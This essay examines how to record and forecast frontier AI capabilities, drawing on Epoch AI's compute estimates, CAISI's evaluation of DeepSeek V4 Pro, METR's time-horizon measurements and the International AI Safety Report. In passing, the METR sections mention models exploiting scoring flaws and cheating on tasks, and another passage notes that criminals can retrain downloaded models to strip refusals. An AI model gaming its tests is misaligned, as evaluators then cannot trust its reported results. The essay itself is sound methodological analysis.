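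When a developer discloses its hardware but not its model's design, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they probably reached, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI, for example, said it trained an image model for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips that can each perform 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent of top speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

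If the developer has disclosed almost nothing, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses them to estimate how much compute the new model probably needed. Using such a figure to show that compute improves scores would be circular, and Epoch tells users to exclude these figures from that kind of analysis. Users can identify them because the database has a field for the estimation method. The Iraq estimate had no equivalent, and its readers couldn't see which judgements rested on other judgements.

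Epoch also grades each record, and each grade stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time:

| Grade | Range | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reported the details, or they follow without assumptions |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Some details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Epoch had to assume key details such as hardware and training time |

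V4 Pro's compute would probably qualify as "Confident", because DeepSeek published both numbers in the formula. That rating gives the range in the entry, which runs from below the EU's threshold to above it. The calculation leaves out the later stages of training, in which DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trained a single model to imitate them. The true total is therefore somewhat higher than the central figure, which is only 3 percent below the threshold.

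The ranges are easy to forget when comparing models. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, almost seven times the figure for V4 Pro, but grades it "Speculative", so the range for GPT-5 runs from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ and includes V4 Pro's figure. GPT-5 probably took more compute, but these two entries don't prove it.

This system gives readers more information than the World Factbook's bare "est" did. Epoch AI's graphs show a small question mark beside speculative values, which warns even readers who never open the documentation. A single grade loses some detail, because it describes only the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and training data size). A model with a published parameter count and a guessed amount of compute gets one low grade for both.

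The database covered more than 3,700 models by 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database, lists fields for notes on each estimate, upper and lower bounds, archived links and the date of the last change. The database is the closest thing to a finished reference baseline for how models are built, but it has no fields for incidents or safeguards, which officials would probably look up first.

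### What developers leave out

DeepSeek disclosed a lot about how it built V4 Pro and very little about what harm the model might do if misused. Its technical report gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the learning rates, and the techniques that kept training stable. The report's table of contents lists no section on safety or misuse. The model card describes the training data only by type, such as public web pages and licensed collections, and doesn't include energy use.

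Developers of the leading closed models tend to do the reverse. Their system cards discuss dangerous capabilities and safeguards at length, but leave out model size and the amount of training data. In the table published with Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which runs to May 2026, the compute column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the inputs to the formula, Epoch would have to use its weaker methods.

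So a baseline that covered both kinds of developer would have different gaps for each. The editor could mark whether a value is missing because the developer withheld it, nobody has tested it, or the editor hasn't looked. Only the first reason bears on the developer's openness. An editor could use the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, as a checklist and record which of its questions a developer had declined to answer.

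### One model, many scores

The main objection to a reference entry of this kind is that even its measured scores are partly inferred, because they depend on elicitation. DeepSeek's own results show how much. It tested V4 Pro in three modes, with these results in percent:

| Test | No reasoning | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
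| Very hard mathematics (Apex) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

A tester who used only the quickest mode would have reported that V4 Pro fails at most competition mathematics, although it can solve nearly all of these problems. Besides reasoning, the modes differ in their text limits and prompts. For the science and mathematics tests, *DeepSeek-V4* gives a text limit of 8,000 tokens in the quickest mode and 384,000 in the maximum one, where DeepSeek also added a prompt instruction that demanded exhaustive reasoning.

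Two careful testers can also get different scores when both use the maximum setting. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, DeepSeek measured 80.6 percent and CAISI measured 74 percent, about what DeepSeek measured with no reasoning. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

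The stricter set-up did not lower every model's score equally, so it changed the comparison between models. DeepSeek's table gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 80.8, 0.2 points away from V4 Pro's. CAISI measured 79 for Opus 4.6, and the gap grew to 5 points. DeepSeek may have adapted its agent software to its own model, or CAISI's standard agent may suit V4 Pro badly, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

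I think the objection is right about the word "capability", but the entry can still stand. "In April 2026, CAISI's agent solved 74 percent of these tasks with V4 Pro, on a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens" is a record, and it stays true if someone else does better. "V4 Pro can solve 74 percent of these tasks" is an inference from that record, and DeepSeek's result suggests the figure is too low. An editor can print the first sentence as fact as long as the conditions stay with the number. If a newspaper or a minister's briefing drops them, the record becomes a bad estimate of what the model can do.

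An editor can list only the conditions that somebody recorded, and outsiders can't rerun DeepSeek's test exactly because its agent software is internal. A successful repeat by a second tester is better evidence than a long list of settings. CAISI repeated the science questions to rule out errors in how it was running the model, and got 90 percent against DeepSeek's 90.1. That is good evidence that the model was working properly when it answered questions, but weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where more can go wrong. A baseline should have a column for who has repeated each result.

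Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen public test questions during training. CAISI used two benchmarks that it describes as held-out and uncontaminated, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro did much worse on them than Opus 4.6 (44 percent against 60, and 46 against 63). This could be because V4 Pro learned the public tests too well, or because it is weaker at these kinds of task. Nobody has compared its results on public and private versions of the same test, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

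### Best-case and consistent performance

Another choice is whether to count what a model can do at least once or what it does every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions and asked each question repeatedly.

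The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try and reached 100 percent when allowed several tries. But they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and every-time scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual questions accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and V4 Pro accepts only text, so only part of the exam applies to it. The finding that carries over is that two models with nearly the same single-try score can differ a lot in consistency.

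Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time (0.97 to the 20th power). An official deciding whether a model can process benefit claims therefore needs the every-time score, while one worried about hackers needs the best-case score, because a hacker can try 50 times and use the one attempt that works.

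That reasoning holds only if the attacker can recognise success. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a novice following laboratory advice may not know which of five answers is right, and a wrong one could waste months. So for biological misuse, consistency may matter almost as much as peak ability.

The entry should print both scores, because readers use a reference work for different purposes. The usual single-try average falls between the two, and neither official can answer their question with it, but it's still worth keeping for comparison with older results. CAISI reported the percentage of tasks V4 Pro solved but no every-time score, so the entry has a row marking that score as not reported.

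### "About 8 months"

CAISI's best-known finding on V4 Pro is that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". The claim appears in the evaluation's opening paragraph, before any test score, and sounds like a measurement.

The route from scores to months has several steps. CAISI first collected results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, item response theory, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

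pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28. Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the scale implies that Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI then looked for an American model that performed similarly to V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

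Each step was reasonable, but another analyst could have made different choices. The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, and V4 Pro fits that assumption poorly. It was within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three mathematics tests but 34 points behind on PortBench. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the eight-month estimate averages a very small lag in mathematics with a much larger one in software and hacking. An agency that cared mainly about hacking would want a different number, and the hacking score is partly extrapolated. The "plus or minus 28" covers only uncertainty within the fitted model, not the choice of tests or weights.

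CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not choose them based on those results. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, and nothing in that report indicates that it committed to them in advance.

Other estimates of the gap differ. DeepSeek wrote that on reasoning tests its model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", because it beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. CAISI, the government tester, thought DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, smaller than the company's estimate. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it put the best downloadable models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

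Converting points to months causes problems too. The average gap behind that four-month figure is 8 points on Epoch's index, which Epoch compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores on the index also change when its compilers add data. DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, scored 144.60 in a table that ran to December 2025 and 146.46 in one that ran to May 2026. Both values are correct for their editions, which is another reason to print the edition's date beside the number.

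Commentators also disagreed about what the figures meant. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, called DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with an American lead of roughly seven months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasted the widening gap in CAISI's chart with the roughly constant gap in independent measurements. A government agency that measures its country's lead over a rival has an interest in the result, as a company does when it tests its own product. Publishing the method, as CAISI did in outline, lets others check for bias without guessing at motives.

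"About 8 months" is therefore an estimate and should be written up as one, with a range. It concerns the past, like Kent's claim that the airfield was military, but it goes well beyond what anyone recorded. The scores belong in the reference entry, and so does the figure of 800 points if the editor marks it as inferred and names the method.

The reference entry can include the weaker statement that V4 Pro was behind the best American models when it came out. CAISI, the Council on Foreign Relations and DeepSeek all accept this, so it is the kind of accepted judgement Martin wanted in a reference book, and an editor could print it with their names. They dispute the size of the gap, so that part of CAISI's sentence belongs in the estimate.

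### The estimate

The four judgements below are an example of a matching estimate. They are dated 5 December 2026, use the probability terms from Directive 203 and are based on the evidence in this section.

1. If independent testers ran the April preview on a broad set of non-public benchmarks, they would find it more than six months behind the best American model then available to the public. This is likely (70 percent).
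2. By 30 June 2027, a government agency or security company will have publicly documented a criminal break-in in which the attackers used V4 Pro, in either version. This is likely (65 percent).
3. A controlled trial would find that the April preview substantially raises novices' success at a harmless stand-in for the core steps of making a biological weapon, compared with internet searches alone. This is unlikely (35 percent).
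4. By 30 April 2027, a downloadable Chinese model will have matched GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. This is very likely (90 percent).

The judgement on the gap gives more weight to CAISI's results than to DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. Epoch's seven-month average also supports the judgement. The probability is not higher, because Epoch's four-month figure for downloadable models suggests a smaller gap, and because CAISI's agent software may have lowered V4 Pro's scores, as the software-repair results suggest. If another tester got close to 60 percent on PortBench with different agent software, the probability should fall below half.

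The judgement about break-ins rests more on criminals' access to V4 Pro than on the model's skill. Its score on hacking challenges was less than half of GPT-5.5's (32 percent against 71) and the same as that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But criminals can run a downloaded model on their own machines, where DeepSeek can't watch them or cut them off, and they can retrain it to remove refusals. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to them than a stronger one that does. The main reason for doubt is that investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran in private, so criminals could use V4 Pro in a break-in without anyone documenting it. If a search turned up a documented case, this judgement would become a record, and the editor would move it to the incidents row of the entry, which is now blank.

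There is much less evidence on biological weapons. V4 Pro answers science questions about as well as Opus 4.6, but those tests don't show whether it can guide a beginner through practical work, and neither CAISI's evaluation nor DeepSeek's model card includes a trial with beginners. The figure of 35 percent reflects the model's strong textbook knowledge, offset by the likelihood that beginners fail for reasons a chatbot can't fix, such as poor laboratory technique. The result of one well-run trial should outweigh this reasoning. Since the weights are public, a government with suitable laboratories could run the trial without asking DeepSeek.

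The forecast about GPT-5.5 is mostly arithmetic. OpenAI released that model on 23 April 2026, a little over 12 months before the deadline. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months on Epoch's index, and DeepSeek and its competitors have released stronger models since the spring. But the longest lag on record was 14 months, which would miss the deadline, so the probability shouldn't be much higher than 90 percent.

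Anyone can score the forecasts about break-ins and GPT-5.5 once their dates arrive, as Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian analysts. Scoring the other two requires someone to run a test. If any of the four turns out to be wrong, no value in the entry changes. A change to the entry matters more, because it can affect the estimate. If CAISI or anyone else published a hacking score of 60 percent for V4-Pro-0813, the editor would add one row, and whoever wrote the estimate would have to reconsider the judgement on break-ins that same day.

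## METR's time-horizon measurements and the forecasts built on them

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a graph that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published since March 2025. The graph plots leading models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario called this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes it as the main input to that team's forecast of when such AIs would arrive.

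The recorded test runs behind the graph belong in a reference baseline, and the time horizons do too if the editor marks them as inferred. A line that continues the trend into 2028 is an estimate, even when it appears on the same graph.

### From test runs to a horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had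 no timed attempts for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

An AI model then attempts each task several times, using software that lets it write and run code. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Because models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring, METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

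Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, its odds of success equal the horizon *h* divided by the task length *t*. On a four-hour task the odds are 2 to 4, a 33 percent chance. On a half-hour task they are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance, so the model's 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

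The formula resembles the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI inferred each task's difficulty from how AI models performed on it, while METR uses human working time. That makes METR's results easier to picture but also easier to misread. A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

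The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix problems. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours.

### The published figures

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR (2026), a March note on how statistical choices affect the results. The interval for that figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. The last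 row comes from a press account of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
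| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | None in Faisal's article |

The January figures for the stronger models are probably a little high. In March METR removed a statistical penalty that had flattened its curves, and this change lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, none took more than 30, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated at over eight hours, so the tests could do little to distinguish stronger models. In May METR added a notice to its results page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal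 reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates too.

METR's estimates of task length can be far off. In its March note, METR estimated that 80 percent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because a task can reach the top of the list either by being long or by having its length overestimated.

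The same note shows how much a horizon depends on the analysis, even when the runs don't change. Using only the private tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved. Without those few failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

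A reference baseline could therefore record as a measured fact that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 long tasks at least once. The inferred horizon would be better given as "about 12 hours" than as "11 hours 59 minutes", since an interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to justify precision to the minute.

The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. If METR chooses easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together and the slope barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger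 people, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Two estimates from one record

To extend the trend, a forecaster assumes that horizons will keep doubling at a fixed rate:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If today's horizon is H₀ and the doubling time *d* stays constant, the horizon will reach H after a time *t* = *d* × log₂(H/H₀).

Suppose two forecasters accept that the best model now has a time horizon of 16 hours, and both estimate when a model will reach 160 hours. That takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. If one assumes a doubling time of four months and the other assumes seven, their estimates are about 13 and about 23 months, even though they started from the same measurement.

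The choice of doubling time, *d*, isn't obvious. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. In its January 2026 edition, METR estimated about 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which starting year the forecaster picks. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November, which means time horizons increase roughly tenfold each year.

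A forecaster also needs a reason to expect the rate to hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January edition, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast allows for one as late as 2027. AI could also speed up its own development, which METR investigated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

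The shape of the curve is also disputed, and a good fit to past data can't settle how it will continue. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the record about equally well but give different dates for the same horizon.

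Doublings of the time horizon do not necessarily represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the difficulty of tasks for AI vary more freely with the time humans take to complete them. They found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth may have come from models crossing the range where difficulty barely rose.

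Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best models had reached a horizon of one work week, or about 40 hours, by November 2026, two more doublings would bring them close to 167 hours. That would happen in mid-2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. Even at seven months per doubling, it would happen in early 2028, before the start of the published range. The original forecast now looks too slow, though the tasks have changed since then.

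### When the tasks change

METR's January edition added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others. The revisions fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that models could pass by cheating. They were sensible improvements, but they moved the series, as these 50 percent horizons show:

| Model | Old task set | New task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
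| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones, though neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so a forecaster extending the trend would now expect the horizon to grow 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, which made a smaller difference.

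Comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure gives a 40-fold increase, which is wrong for both sets. METR avoided this error by testing 14 of 33 models on both sets, so readers can see how much the estimates changed. It did not re-estimate the other 19 because some were no longer publicly available and others were too old to work easily with the new software. METR therefore still uses figures from the old set for the earliest models in its long-run trend.

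An editor can't fix this later if the developer has withdrawn the model. Whoever maintains a baseline should keep the old tasks, run each new model on both the old and new tasks for a while, and start a new column when the tasks change.

Press accounts have already mixed up the editions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time for task length in the original plot as four months. The original figure was about seven months, and the faster rate came from later data.

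### Scoring a forecast

People can check forecasts against a dated record that uses the same tasks throughout. On the Brier score, which Mandel and Barnes used for the Canadian analysts, a 70 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's score on average. If events of some kind happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who gives them 70 percent has an average squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who gives 95 percent to sound decisive averages about 0.27. A single result shows little, because events that a good forecaster puts at 70 percent will often not happen.

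Time horizons are much shorter when models must answer without first writing out their reasoning, and researchers have checked one forecast of how these horizons would grow. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and the doubling time at roughly a year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* restates the researchers' median prediction, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated its horizon at between eight minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that range is above seven minutes, so horizons passed that mark more than a year early. This is a fair check because the tasks were the same. But the median alone doesn't show how surprised the forecasters should be, because they might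 have given such an early arrival a 40 percent chance or a 2 percent chance.

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, but warned that the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at that length.

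GPT-6 Astra's "about a work week" is at the edge of the January forecast, whose 80th percentile of 40 hours implies a 20 percent chance of a higher figure. That part of the forecast scores 0.64 if the year ends at 42 hours and 0.04 if it ends at 38, but METR can't measure a week-long horizon precisely enough to distinguish these outcomes. The definition of a week also matters, since a 167-hour working month implies a week of 38.5 hours, and the tasks have changed since January. The safest conclusion is that progress so far is near the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March figure. Her revision seems to have put too much weight on one noisy measurement and a few impressive demonstrations, though the year isn't over and stronger models may still appear.

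Other forecasts from the same graph were too fast. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter read the faster AI 2027 curve as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes that August, and METR's March note implies only a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 50 percent horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When they reached only a little over two, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but had involved no very large jumps.

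Anyone who wants to score such forecasts should settle in advance which tasks, success rate and analysis will count. "80 percent success" can mean an 80 percent chance on a task of median difficulty or an 80 percent average across tasks. Suppose a model's success rates on three one-hour tasks are 95, 80 and 20 percent. It meets the standard on the middle task, but its average is only 65 percent. METR's figure is closer to the first meaning, while an employer deciding whether to delegate a pile of work needs the second. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80 percent horizons are too long by about a factor of ten for this reason.

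### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a computer can check the result. Much research work has neither. In November METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its researchers score them, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models had still improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings can't be converted into hours, and METR has few such tasks, so the results can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

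Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI does at work. According to Faisal, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work to estimate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. These higher figures are estimates that other people derived from Epoch's index of benchmarks, and they concern a different kind of task, so Naam's comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

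His stronger point is that the gap grew between June and October. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which would keep the gap roughly constant. Both findings could be right, because METR's messier tasks were still tests with automatic scoring. If Naam is right, a forecaster can't convert METR's time horizons to workplace horizons by dividing by a fixed number. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, but people disagree about what the difference means.

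### Legg and Erdil in November 2026

Two forecasts made within days of the November update appear to differ widely. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 as a provisional figure. "Minimal AGI" is his term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. Two days later, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

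These forecasts concern different events. Matching a typical person is much easier than surpassing every expert, and Erdil's 20 percent also requires that AI surpass them through an intelligence explosion. If Minimal AGI arrives in 2027 and no explosion follows by the end of 2028, Legg would score 0.12 and Erdil 0.04, both better than a coin toss. Full automation could still take until 2040, because companies may need years to reorganise work around a capable system, and robots may lag behind software.

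Both men could consult the same METR results, but neither forecast follows from them. The results make it hard to dispute that models have become much better at long software tasks. They are much less useful for deciding when such a model counts as AGI, or whether automated research would speed itself up enough to cause an intelligence explosion. More runs of the same tasks would do little to settle either question.

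Legg and Erdil could find out how much they disagree by giving odds on one event that METR can check. For example, each could state the probability that a model will reach a 160-hour horizon by 31 December 2027, measured on the November 2026 tasks with the current analysis. If Legg said 85 percent and Erdil said 30 percent, METR's results could show within 13 months whose expectation was closer. If both said 80 percent, their disagreement would be about what happens after a model can do a month of software work, and they would need a different test for that.

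## The International AI Safety Report and the UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

Two public reports come closest to being official references on frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, summarizes published research for governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of the British government's own tests. Both contain more findings than forecasts and mostly separate the two. But neither has an entry for each model, and some of their best-known figures went out of date within months.

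### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat, according to a release from the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

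A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also review the report. The writers keep "full discretion" over the content and make no specific policy recommendations.

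Governments can therefore comment on the report without agreeing with it, which spares the writers the kind of bargaining over numbers that the CIA and the military went through in Saigon in 1967. The drawback is that nobody is committed to the findings. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government, so a minister can't cite a finding as something her own officials have accepted.

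### Findings and outlooks in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has sections called "Current capabilities" and "Capabilities by 2030", and the wording usually changes between them. A typical finding is that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. The matching outlook starts with a condition: "If capabilities continue to improve at their current rate", AI systems will by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days.

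The outlook is mostly arithmetic, and it gives no probability that the rate will hold. "By 2030" is also imprecise. If task length doubles every seven months, half an hour in December 2025 becomes 64 hours (eight working days) by January 2030 and about 190 hours (24 working days) by December 2030.

The finding about half-hour tasks is also less exact than it sounds. "Reliably" appears to mean a success rate of about 80 percent, so the agent fails about one time in five. The edition gives the task length at 80 percent success as 25 minutes in one place and 20 to 30 minutes in another, and the length at 50 percent success as both "just over two hours" and 2.5 hours. These differences are small and may come from rounding or different models. A reference work would avoid them by keeping one dated entry and referring to it everywhere else.

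Some statements about the present are really estimates. On the risk that AI systems escape human control, the executive summary says that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", without giving a likelihood or a level of confidence. Nearly 20 pages later, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do something dangerous. A minister who read only the summary would miss that caveat, as senior readers probably missed the caveats in the 1967 estimate on Vietnam.

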